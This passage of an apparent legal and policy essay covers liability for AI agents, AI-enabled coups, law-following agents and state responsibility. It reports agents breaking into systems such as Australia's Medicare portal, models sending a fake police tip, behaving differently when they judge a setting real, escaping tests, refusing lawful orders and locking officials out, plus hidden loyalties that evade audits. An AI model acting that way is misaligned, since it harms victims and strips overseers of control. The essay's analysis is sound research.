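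Relying on lawsuits requires a law under which victims can win. Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, warns that an agent could do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that current law would hold nobody responsible. That won't be true in every case, since a careless company may owe damages for negligence. But a victim with only financial losses could easily lose, and the company might then have little reason to change. An administration that relies on lawsuits should want Congress to close this gap.

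On 29 September the White House announced that AI executives had signed a set of safety commitments. Roll Call reports that Donald Trump called them "morally binding". The commitments make each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and list layers of controls and audits. At a hearing the next day, Democratic senator Andy Kim said voluntary commitments were not enough.

The commitments could still have some legal effect. A victim could use them as evidence of what the industry considers reasonable care. If a company told its customers it had controls that it didn't have, it might also have deceived them, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could take action.

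Ohm told the senators that the FTC could use its power over unfair and deceptive practices against AI companies. The commission doesn't need to prove that a company intended an unfair practice, which avoids the main difficulty with the CFAA. It does have to show substantial harm to consumers, and it usually can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind. The FTC's chairman has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, so a company couldn't expect the commission to accept that the agent was to blame. The commission would still have to show what the company had done wrong.

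The White House took a firmer tone on 9 October, when its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The Force said it would not tolerate companies failing to take responsibility, but such a warning doesn't give victims a right to compensation.

### The case against strict liability

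Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which goes further than Hawley and Murphy's bill. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

Critics usually object that liability would slow down American AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) raised this objection to the AI LEAD Act, and several Republicans at the September hearing worried about falling behind China. The objection is stronger against a rule that makes even careful companies pay, because the AI LEAD Act would mostly punish companies that fail to take reasonable care.

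The hacking test from the negligence example shows why. If the company spends the $2 million on isolation, a 2% chance of a $50 million break-in remains, an average loss of $1 million. The victims bear that loss under negligence, and the company bears it under strict liability. The company would take the same precaution under either rule, because it costs less than the harm it prevents. But strict liability affects whether the company runs the test at all. If the test is worth $2.5 million to the company, it gains $500,000 by running the test under negligence. Under strict liability it would lose $500,000 on average, so it cancels the test.

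Cancelling the test is the right decision if nobody else benefits, since the test costs strangers more than it earns the company. But suppose it would also have revealed weaknesses that other companies could fix, and that finding them was worth $3 million to those companies. The company can't charge them for that benefit, so strict liability stops a test that was worth running. It could also prevent worthwhile safety research, or the release of open-weight models that hospitals and universities use without paying the developer.

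Strict liability could also discourage companies from looking for break-ins, because they would have to pay for every one they found. Anthropic found its first cases by searching its own records, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion the same way. Negligence can also discourage searching, because a company may find in its old logs that staff ignored a warning. But negligence, unlike strict liability, gives a defence to a careful company that searches and reports what it finds.

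A developer may also have little control over how other people use its model. If someone downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and connects it to a bank account, the developer can't monitor what happens next. A large company could buy insurance against claims, but a small one might stop publishing models or close, and if it went bankrupt it couldn't compensate anyone.

These are good arguments against making every developer pay for everything an agent does. They are weaker when a company is running the agent itself and a stranger gets hurt. The stranger could not have prevented the harm, may never have heard of the company and would struggle to prove carelessness because the company holds the records. Ohm's proposal, which is limited to serious injury and death, would cover the worst of these cases without affecting most research.

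Congress could preserve companies' incentive to look for break-ins by reducing the damages for a company that finds one and tells the victim within a few days. In a case of death or serious injury, the reduction could apply to punitive damages but should not apply to compensation for the victim's actual losses. A company that kept the discovery to itself for four weeks, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, would get no reduction.

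## Human factions that seize or misuse AI from within

In a splinter group, the people exceed their authority, but the AI may follow every instruction they give it. Monitoring the AI for disobedience therefore won't reveal the group.

### Four kinds of splinter group

Employees may leave with a copy of a model's parameters, or with the designs of the chips and software used to train it. The company can cancel their log-ins immediately, but the copy will still work, and the company may never find out who is using it.

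Executives can misuse their company's AI without stealing anything, because they already have access to it. Suppose a chief executive expects the board to dismiss him on Monday. Over the weekend he has the company's best unreleased model search the directors' email for embarrassing material and draft threats to them. He uses the model every day, so his log-in looks normal, even though the board hasn't permitted this use. He could also use the model against the state, for example to hack a regulator that is investigating the company.

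Officials can also misuse the state's own AI. A tax official might tell an agent to audit everyone who gave money to the opposition. She is entitled to order audits, so only her reason for choosing these people makes the order unlawful. A government power to shut down dangerous systems is little help if the officials who hold it are part of the scheme.

A military unit that breaks from its command takes weapons as well as software. Its commander may keep using drones and targeting agents after headquarters orders the unit back to barracks. Headquarters can revoke the unit's credentials, but equipment that can keep working when an enemy jams its radio may also keep working when headquarters tries to switch it off. If fighting followed, the laws of war could bind the unit, and if it won and formed a government, its acts could count as acts of the state.

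### Taking power with fewer people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this kind of obstacle. Its three premises are that AI can replace the people whose refusal once stopped a seizure of power, that models may carry hidden loyalties, and that a few people may have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

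The importance of refusal fits with other research on coups. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) presents a model for estimating the causes of coups from cross-country data. In the model, a coup's success depends on whether citizens, officers and politicians can coordinate when none of them is sure what will happen.

Replacing people with AI agents that always obey could make a plot less likely to be stopped by a refusal. Suppose a plot needs twenty officers, each has a 10% chance of refusing, and a single refusal would stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that none refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI agents replace fifteen of them, that chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

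Human officers watch one another when deciding whether to obey an order, and one visible refusal can encourage the next. Replacing officers with AI agents therefore removes both their potential refusals and the example those refusals might have set for others.

Agents can't yet replace everyone a coup needs. An agent can write orders and track opponents, but people still have to occupy the parliament building and arrest those who resist. The need for human participants protects against coups, but this protection will weaken as armies and police forces buy more autonomous vehicles and drones. Replacing people with AI won't necessarily help plotters, though. If copies of one model fill fifteen posts the plotters need, and the model reliably refuses to take part in a coup, the plotters have to overcome that refusal in every post or find people to do the work instead.

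A model has a hidden loyalty if somebody has secretly trained it to favour a particular person or group while it otherwise behaves normally. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted such loyalties in research models. Black-box audits, which examine a model only from the outside, missed the loyalties when the auditors didn't know whom the loyalty served, and usually missed them even when the auditors did. Checking the training data worked better.

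These loyalties applied only in narrow circumstances. A model helping to run a coup might have to stay loyal through months of varied work, and developers still struggle to make models follow even the goals they train for openly. But a narrow loyalty could be enough if the plotters needed the model's help only once. Whoever plants the loyalty also has to hide it from colleagues, which gets easier as agents do more of the work of training new models.

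The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* discusses exclusive access to advanced AI. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release and limited it to staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing. The partners, which include Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The post predicts that competitors, and eventually open models, will catch up. That would end the exclusive access, but it would also let small groups of all kinds do more damage.

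The paper's greater concern is who controls access in the meantime. A private company decides which institutions may use a strategically important model, and therefore which of them can prepare defenses against it. Plotters would have good reason to pressure or infiltrate that company.

Insiders can also have exclusive access to an unrestricted version of a model that everyone else uses with safeguards. For example, a competitor that matched Fable 5 would not give the public what the selected users of Mythos 5 had.

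The premise about refusal seems the most solid of the three. A president who wanted an obedient workforce would need only a budget for replacing civil servants with agents that never refuse, not secret training or a lead over other countries. But plotters would risk a misaligned system taking power for itself. In an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one contributor pointed out that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use humans to control it at the same time.

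### Making a plot harder to carry out

A company can divide authority over its most capable models. It could require approval from two people who report to different superiors before anyone copies the parameters, changes the training data or runs many agents without safeguards. The chief executive in the earlier example would then need the head of security to approve his weekend project, and she would need protection against him firing her for refusing. Davidson and colleagues would also have several independent parties share access to the most capable systems, so that no small group had exclusive access.

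Divided authority fails if both people belong to the group. It also gives more people access to something worth stealing. Another objection in the online discussion was that leaders could misuse anti-coup measures to install their own allies. For example, a president could dismiss the officials who approve military uses of AI and say he was protecting the country from plotters. Giving these officials fixed terms and having more than one body appoint them would make this harder.

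Logs help only if insiders cannot rewrite them. A common method is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from that entry and the previous entry's fingerprint, so that changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the company sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body every hour, and an executive deletes Saturday's requests on Sunday, the outside body can detect that the fingerprints no longer match.

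Readers of such a log can verify that nobody has altered it, but not that its entries were true when they were made. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) describes the trial of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, which revealed that he had asked a former intern to swipe his badge while he was away. An accurate, unaltered record of those swipes could still mislead someone about where he was. Somebody also has to read the logs, and may need to know what an executive's job involves to notice that his requests are strange.

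Auditors who look for hidden loyalties in a model should be able to inspect its training data and see who changed it, because questioning the finished model is not enough. A government that buys AI agents for its army could require this access in the contract and use auditors from outside the defence ministry.

### Protecting people who report a plot

The colleagues of a splinter group are often the first to notice it, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of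 a catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. Officers and directors receive the reports at least once a quarter, but the company doesn't have to send a report to an officer or director accused in it. That exception would matter a great deal if the chief executive were misusing the model.

An engineer on the billing team who noticed the chief executive's weekend project would not be in the protected group. The project might not involve a "catastrophic risk" either, because the act uses that term for particular dangers, including expert help with biological weapons, a model evading its developer's or user's control, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Crimes that an executive closely directed a model to commit could fall outside all of these.

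Other laws partly fill the gap. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report to a government agency what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected crime. The engineer could therefore take evidence to the attorney general, but she would not be protected if she posted the model's parameters online to prove her point.

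Reporting is harder when the splinter group is inside the government, because the group may control the office that receives the report. Employees need at least one way to report to a body the executive branch can't dismiss, such as a legislative committee or a court.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Prosecutors can charge employees who leave with trade secrets, as they did with Ding. He joined Google in 2019 and, according to prosecutors, began stealing files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) describes the material as thousands of pages about the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic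 espionage.

Unlike ordinary trade secret theft, economic espionage requires the thief to know or intend that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved this. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found no indication at trial that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the Chinese government, or that Ding intended to give anyone in that government the secrets.

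The theft convictions stood, and each carried up to ten years in prison. But on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing his conviction.

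A sentence of under a year is unlikely to deter someone who expects a stolen model to make him rich. Motive also matters, because the trade secret offence requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically. An engineer starting a rival company fits that description. Four engineers who publish a model's parameters for free because they think everyone should have them fit it less well, although prosecutors could argue that whoever used the model would benefit.

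Executives and officials who misuse a system they are allowed to use may be harder still to prosecute for hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. The tax official who audits the opposition's donors could make the same argument. Prosecutors would have to use other laws, such as those on abuse of office or civil rights.

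### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Prosecution usually comes after the damage is done, and a faction that takes power may never be prosecuted. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes building agents that are loyal to their principals but refuse to break the law for them. The alternative is what the paper calls an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would be bad for its principal.

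In one imagined case, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI hacking agents to kill her opponent. The agents take control of his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers might have refused because they thought the order was wrong or feared prison. An AI agent does not fear prison and has no reason to testify against the president in exchange for a lighter sentence.

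O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal borrows from agency law, under which human agents have no duty to obey unlawful instructions and are responsible for their own crimes even if a principal ordered them. The proposal would impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights, making them what it calls "legal actors". Since punishment may not influence software, the law would require developers and deployers to design agents that comply. The case for this is strongest in government, where a deployer might have to show that an agent follows the law before using it.

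Another of the paper's examples shows why suing afterwards may not be enough. An AI agent running a state prison withholds a prisoner's medicine, and he loses part of his sight. He could have sued a human warden under a federal civil rights law, but that law applies to a "person", and the state itself may be immune. Without a new rule, the prisoner may have nobody to sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues would not require agents to obey every law perfectly. They give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, and would sometimes let agents take actions that might turn out to be illegal. They prefer law to a developer's own moral rules because elected legislatures have a better claim to decide such questions than a company's employees.

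That argument is weaker where legislatures aren't free. An agent that follows the law would help a dictator enforce a law against criticising him. It would also protect less against leaders who change the law before taking power, unless a constitution still forbade this and the agent gave the constitution priority.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the legal basis and technical feasibility of law-following AI, and compares legal actors with entities in Spanish law that lack legal personality. The technical question looks harder. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. A tester can give an agent unlawful orders in a simulation, but passing that test wouldn't prove that the agent would refuse such orders from a real president, because Anthropic's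 experiments in 2026 showed that what a model does can depend on whether it judges its surroundings to be real.

### How far the comparison with soldiers goes

American military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who disobeys one risks punishment if it turns out to be lawful. But he can't excuse a crime by saying he was following orders if he knew they were unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. In 1973 a military appeals court upheld the murder conviction of Lieutenant William Calley, who said he had acted on orders when he killed civilians at My Lai in Vietnam. International criminal law also denies the defence when an order was manifestly unlawful, and it treats all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

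This is a useful model for AI agents because it limits refusal to clear cases. Soldiers aren't allowed to review every order as a judge would, and an army could hardly function if they all did.

But Calley could see that the people in front of him were unarmed. An agent may know only what its inputs show, and the person giving the unlawful order may control those inputs. That person could tell the hacking agents that the campaign bus is an empty test vehicle. They could also divide the work, so that one agent studies the route, another looks for flaws in the bus's software, and neither has enough information to recognise a murder.

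Plotters can also test orders on a copy of an AI agent before using them. If a colonel asks a captain to join a coup and the captain refuses, the captain can report him. With a copy of the agent, the colonel can try a hundred versions of the order, erase the copy's memory after each refusal and then use the version that works. Logs that he can't erase would give investigators a record of these attempts.

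A human captain who misunderstands the law may keep one company in its barracks, but a mistake in an AI model could make every agent in the army refuse the same lawful order at once. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, and plotters would have to trick more than one model.

### When the agent misjudges the law

Suppose a health ministry's agent refuses an order to send the police the addresses of several thousand patients. If the order is part of an illegal plan to round up opposition supporters, the refusal protects the patients from a faction. But if the police are trying to reach people exposed to a dangerous infection, under an emergency law that the agent has misread, the ministry has lost control of its own system when it most needs it.

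An agent that refuses the illegal plan stays within its authority, because the minister had no power to authorise the plan. An agent that wrongly refuses the lawful order has failed at its job. If it also locks officials out of the database to protect the patients, it has gone rogue, even if the reasons in its logs seem good.

The decision to refuse can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the order is unlawful, H the harm from carrying out an unlawful order, and C the cost of refusing a lawful one. Refusing does less expected harm when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when:

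p > C/(C + H)

If wrongly handing over the addresses would be 99 times as bad as wrongly withholding them, the agent should refuse once the order is more than 1% likely to be illegal. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Wrongly refusing an order to shoot down an incoming missile might be nine times as bad as wrongly obeying it, which would put the threshold at 90%.

Nobody can measure these harms precisely, so whoever estimates them has a lot of power. A faction could make an agent obey almost any order by telling it that refusal would be catastrophic, and an agent that made its own estimates could refuse almost any order. Legislators or courts should therefore set the standard in advance for broad types of order, with a low threshold for refusing orders to arrest or kill people and a higher one for refusing orders in ordinary administration.

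The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on what the agent does next. It could stop, explain which law it thinks the order would break, preserve the record and send the question to a duty judge or an inspector outside the minister's control. If the judge answers within an hour, the mistake delays the ministry by no more than that. There would be no time for this against an incoming missile, so systems that have to act within seconds need limits that humans have agreed beforehand.

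The agent should not go further on its own by copying itself, sabotaging other systems or contacting anyone it thinks should know. Anthropic's models sent the police a fake tip during testing, which shows what can go wrong when a model decides for itself which outsiders to contact. The agent should also let its operators switch it off, even if it suspects them, because an agent that decides which shutdown orders are legitimate could wrongly reject one and keep running.

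Plotters can switch off an agent that refuses and look for another model, or for people, to do the work. They would still lose time, leave evidence and have to find willing helpers, roughly as plotters did before AI.

### Challenging an order in court

People also disagree about what the law requires, and a company that thinks a government order is unlawful can ask a court to decide. Anthropic obeyed the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but disputed the danger, and Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court. Neither had broken away from the state's control, since the law allows such challenges.

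A company ordered to shut down a model can also ask the court to suspend the order while the case continues. If the judge agrees, the company may keep the model running. The company defies the court if it runs the model after the judge refuses, or if it loses its last appeal and secretly moves the model to servers abroad. Its employees then have to choose between their employer and the law, and those who refuse to help the company are not the splinter group.

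American courts generally expect people to obey an injunction until a court lifts it, even if it turns out to be wrong. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the punishment of civil rights leaders, including Martin Luther King Jr., who had marched in defiance of an injunction. It did so despite serious doubts about whether the ordinance behind the injunction was constitutional. The rule can be unjust, and a company with a strong case may lose months of business while it waits. But without the rule, every company could decide for itself which injunctions to obey.

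Officials have to obey court rulings too. If a court struck down a shutdown order and officials kept enforcing it by threatening the company's cloud provider, they would be acting outside their authority. An agent that follows the law would need a reliable way to tell how the court had ruled, such as a digitally signed copy of the ruling, because either side might give it a forged one.

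## When a state answers for agents and factions it does not control

A government that finds a foreign AI agent in its computers can complain to the company that ran it. Under international law, it can hold the company's home state responsible only if the agent's conduct counts as the state's own (legal attribution) and breaks an obligation the state owed. Legal attribution differs from tracing the agent, because investigators can know whose agent broke in and still have no state to hold responsible.

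Most of the rules appear in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and accept it as law.

### Acts that count as the state's own

A state normally answers for its officials but not for its citizens or companies. Five of the Articles matter most for AI agents and factions.

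| Article | What counts as an act of the state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Conduct of any state organ, from the army to a local council | An army's cyber unit uses an agent to switch off a neighbour's radar |
| 7 | Conduct of an organ acting in its official capacity, even beyond its authority or against orders | The same agent goes on to disable a hospital that its orders had put off limits |
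| 8 | Conduct of private people acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | An intelligence service hires criminals to run hacking agents against a target it has chosen |
| 10 | Conduct of a rebel movement that becomes the government or founds a new state | A colonel's faction uses army agents to rob a foreign bank, then takes power |
| 11 | Conduct that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A company's rogue agent enters a foreign ministry, and the home government claims the operation and orders the company to continue it |

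Under Article 7, a state can't escape responsibility by showing that its officials disobeyed orders. The International Law Commission's commentary cites the case of a Frenchman named Caire, whom two Mexican officers shot after failing to extort money from him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that came with it. The rule doesn't cover what officials do as private individuals, but an army could hardly argue that an AI agent had acted in a private capacity, since it has none.

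An act attributed to a state is unlawful only if it also breaches one of the state's international obligations. International law has no general ban on spying, so a state may breach no obligation if its army's AI agent strays into a foreign ministry's server and reads a few files. The state probably does breach one if the agent disables a hospital.

Article 7 also covers factions inside the government. If a few officials secretly use their ministry's agent to sabotage a foreign newspaper, the state is responsible even if the rest of the government disowns them. Once a faction breaks away and builds its own organisation, the state is generally not responsible for its actions, because the government can no longer control it. The state may still be at fault if it acts in bad faith or is negligent in suppressing the revolt.

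If the faction wins, its acts from the start of the struggle count as the state's. The colonel's new government would have to answer for the bank robbery. The rule doesn't apply merely because a peace deal gives a few former rebels seats in the cabinet. The hardest acts to classify are those in the first hours of a mutiny, when a unit may still be taking some orders from headquarters. The commentary's test is whether the movement's structures are independent of the state's. A unit's orders and log-in records could help show when it broke away.

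Under Article 11, a state must do more than express approval to become responsible for the conduct of others. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and decided to continue it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held that this made the continuing occupation an act of the Iranian state. A minister who only praised a company's AI agent for embarrassing a foreign rival would not make the state responsible under this article.

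### Two tests of control

Article 8 deals with private people whom a state uses. The legal scholar Mačák argues that it contains three separate standards: instructions, direction and control. Under the article's commentary, too, meeting any one of them is enough. Courts have disagreed most about control.

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua wanted the ICJ to hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. In 1986 the court ruled that Nicaragua would have to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. Money, equipment and general influence were not enough. The United States was responsible for its own support of the contras and for the particular acts it had directed.

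A UN war crimes tribunal used a looser test in 1999 in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. It had to decide whether Yugoslavia's role made the war in Bosnia international. The tribunal held that "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces was enough, meaning that Yugoslavia helped plan and supervise their military operations as well as paying and equipping them.

Suppose a ministry funds a group of hackers, supplies their AI agents and helps plan their campaign, but the hackers decide on their own to attack a hospital. The ministry probably has overall control of the group, which is the Tadić test, but it doesn't have effective control of the attack. In 2007 the ICJ refused to use the Tadić test for state responsibility, so a government making a claim about the hospital would have to prove effective control.

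Neither test fits a rogue agent, because both depend on whether a state controls somebody who is carrying out the act. If the company running an agent has lost control of it, a government that only funds or regulates the company is even less likely to control it. The commentary on Article 8 also excludes conduct that was peripheral to an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control".

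According to the commentary, however, a state that has effective control of an operation answers for acts within it even when someone ignored particular instructions. Suppose an intelligence service directs a contractor's agent to copy files from a smuggler's server, and the agent deletes them against orders. The deletion is probably part of the operation. If the agent then breaks into a university abroad to get more computing power, the service has a much better argument that the agent escaped its control.

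The commentary treats a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company is exercising public powers or the state used its ownership to bring about the particular result. The actions of a rogue agent from a state-owned laboratory would therefore not automatically count as the government's.

### The army's agent and the company's agent

Suppose two identical agents escape from tests in the same country, and each does the same damage to a foreign port by disabling its scheduling system. One belongs to the army and the other to a software company. The army forbade its agent to leave the test, but Articles 4 and 7 probably still make the agent's attack an act of the state. The attack by the company's agent isn't attributable to the state unless the government directed it or later adopted it.

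Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* says that AI agents' actions are "not directly attributable to a state". This is generally true of a company's agent, but the claim is too broad for an agent used by an army.

Private acts generally don't count as the state's. If they did, governments would have to answer for everything their citizens did and would have a strong motive to watch them all. But this rule also rewards a government for leaving risky work to companies.

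An American programme could test whether Article 5 or only Article 8 applies to a company's AI agent. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum of summer 2026 that calls for authorised companies, under federal control, to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents. Suppose a company's agent pursues a criminal group and wrongly shuts down a foreign hospital's server. Article 5 covers companies that exercise governmental authority given to them by law, and Article 7 extends to their unauthorised acts. The United States would therefore be responsible for the shutdown if a court applied Article 5, but it could argue that the agent had escaped its control if the court applied only Article 8.

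### State agents or tools

The Articles refer to persons, groups and entities, and their drafters had humans in mind. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution therefore depends on finding some human conduct, not necessarily the operator's, that contributed to the violation. If an air-defence system fires automatically and its operator has only seconds to cancel, the commander's decision to switch it on and set its limits matters more than what the operator does.

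Boutin also considers future systems so independent that their acts have only a weak link to any human decision. One solution would be to treat the system itself as an agent of the state, acting under the state's instructions or control under Article 8. Article 7 might then cover acts that exceeded the system's authority. This would help a victim who couldn't find out which official had made the crucial mistake. Boutin objects that it would encourage people to see AI systems as legal persons or moral agents, and she would rather keep the law focused on human decisions.

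Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, treats AI as a capability that a state chooses to deploy. On this view, the state answers for the reasonably foreseeable consequences, even if nobody intended them. His example is Stuxnet, malware reportedly designed for specific industrial control systems, which spread beyond its target. Such malware carries an obvious risk of spreading, so a state that releases it can't call the spread unforeseeable. Only an exceptionally sophisticated manipulation of an AI system by an outsider might break the connection between the state's decision and the harm.

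A foreseeability test could give a state too easy an excuse, since agents often do things their developers did not predict. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) argues that Article 4 covers a system fielded by a state organ, no matter what carried out the action. This seems the better approach. A court could treat the agent as a tool and ask whether the army was running it. Foreseeability would still matter where the obligation was a duty to take care.

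The state might then plead *force majeure*, meaning that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to comply. Article 23 allows this plea unless the state's own conduct helped cause the situation or the state had accepted the risk. A state would find the plea hard to use if its army had deployed an agent after seeing similar agents exceed their orders.

Nayak and colleagues also propose a treaty clause that could help such an army. A state would escape responsibility if it proved both that its system met a standard of human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The standard uses a weighted average of five scores between 0 and 1, which measure how well the state can understand, predict, override and audit the system, and how much time it has to intervene. The passing mark is 0.875 for a target that is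 85% likely to be civilian and 0.98 for one that is certainly civilian. None of the eleven real operations in the paper passes, though the scores and weights are only illustrative.

The high standard would limit the exception, but the exception applies specifically to rogue agents. Article 7 holds a state responsible for an organ that exceeds its authority, however good the state's controls were. The proposed clause would replace that rule with a defence for states whose controls met the standard.

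### The duty to stop harm to other states

A state that isn't responsible for a private act may still be responsible for failing to deal with it. The duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable steps against serious harm that originates in its territory and affects other states.

The leading case is *Corfu Channel*. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and many sailors died. The ICJ never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania kept a close watch on the strait, must have known about the mines and failed to warn the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

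The court allowed Britain to rely on inferences about what Albania knew, because a victim usually can't go into another country to collect evidence. But it did not assume that Albania knew everything that happened on its territory. In the 2007 genocide case, the court said that a state's duty to prevent genocide under the Genocide Convention begins when the state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. It held Serbia responsible for failing to try to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, although it did not attribute the massacre itself to Serbia.

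A state's duty also depends on its capacity to act. A government can order a shutdown at a data centre in its capital, but perhaps not at one in a province that rebels hold. *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government* points out that victims in such areas may have little recourse, because armed groups generally aren't directly responsible under the present rules either. Even a capable state doesn't have to guarantee success. If officials order a company to stop an agent within minutes of learning about it, and warn the countries at risk, the state has probably met its duty even if the agent escapes.

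States disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands say it does. Supporters argue that *Corfu Channel* set out a general principle, which applies to servers as much as to coastal waters. Britain and Israel doubt that a binding rule exists, and the United States has not accepted one. In 2015 a UN group of government experts listed a similar commitment among voluntary norms, which it worded as what states "should" do. Britain argues that states would not have called it voluntary if they already considered it binding. Governments also worry that a binding duty would require them to monitor private networks, though a duty to act on what they know or ought to know need not go that far.

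The UN norm also fits rogue agents poorly because it refers to "internationally wrongful acts", and a break-in by a company's agent isn't one unless it is attributable to a state. *Governing AI Agents Globally* interprets the duty as covering harm from malfunctioning agents as well as misused ones, but says only that international law "arguably" imposes it.

### Australia's case over Medicare

Hollingworth reports that after an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech to the UN and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. To make a legal claim against the United States, Australia would have to notify the American government, and a complaint to the company doesn't count as notice.

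Australia probably couldn't show that the break-in was an act of the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent had been asked to research medical spending. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that American officials directed this task. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies to use their technology in classified systems, but such a general relationship falls far short of effective control.

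Australia would do better to claim that the United States failed in its duty of due diligence. It would first have to persuade the United States, or a court, that the duty binds states in cyberspace. It would then have to prove what American officials knew and could have done, and that the intrusion was serious enough for the duty to apply.

The main difficulty would be proving knowledge. OpenAI itself seems not to have discovered the breach until August, and none of the year's break-ins was public in June. The ICJ could infer that Albania knew about mines in a strait it was watching, but the American government doesn't normally watch a company's test runs. Australia could argue that officials should have recognised the danger from increasingly capable agents. The United States would reply that worrying about AI in general is very different from knowing that this agent might attack a foreign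 government.

The government's capacity to act would be easier to prove, because its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, issued six days before the Medicare breach, had taken both models offline within hours. It could plainly have acted against OpenAI too if it had known of a reason to.

The harm was small. According to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, quoted by Information Age, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had deleted data, kept access or reached patients' records. Australia could still argue that altering a government server without permission violated its sovereignty. States disagree about that too, and Britain holds that sovereignty alone creates no specific rule against such intrusions.

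If Australia won, the United States would owe reparation, which could include an apology and compensation for the cost of investigating the breach and securing the portal. Australia could also ask for an assurance that it wouldn't happen again, such as a rule requiring American developers to notify foreign victims promptly. Any negligence by Australia that contributed to the damage would count against it. But Australia has no easy way to get a judgment, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua dispute. Unless a treaty gave the court jurisdiction, the United States would have to agree to the case.

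A claim over a similar breach in December 2026 would be much stronger. By then American officials had heard months of testimony about agents breaking into other people's systems, so they could hardly say they were unaware of the risk. The dispute would be over whether they had taken reasonable steps, and relying on companies' voluntary commitments might not be enough.

### Countermeasures

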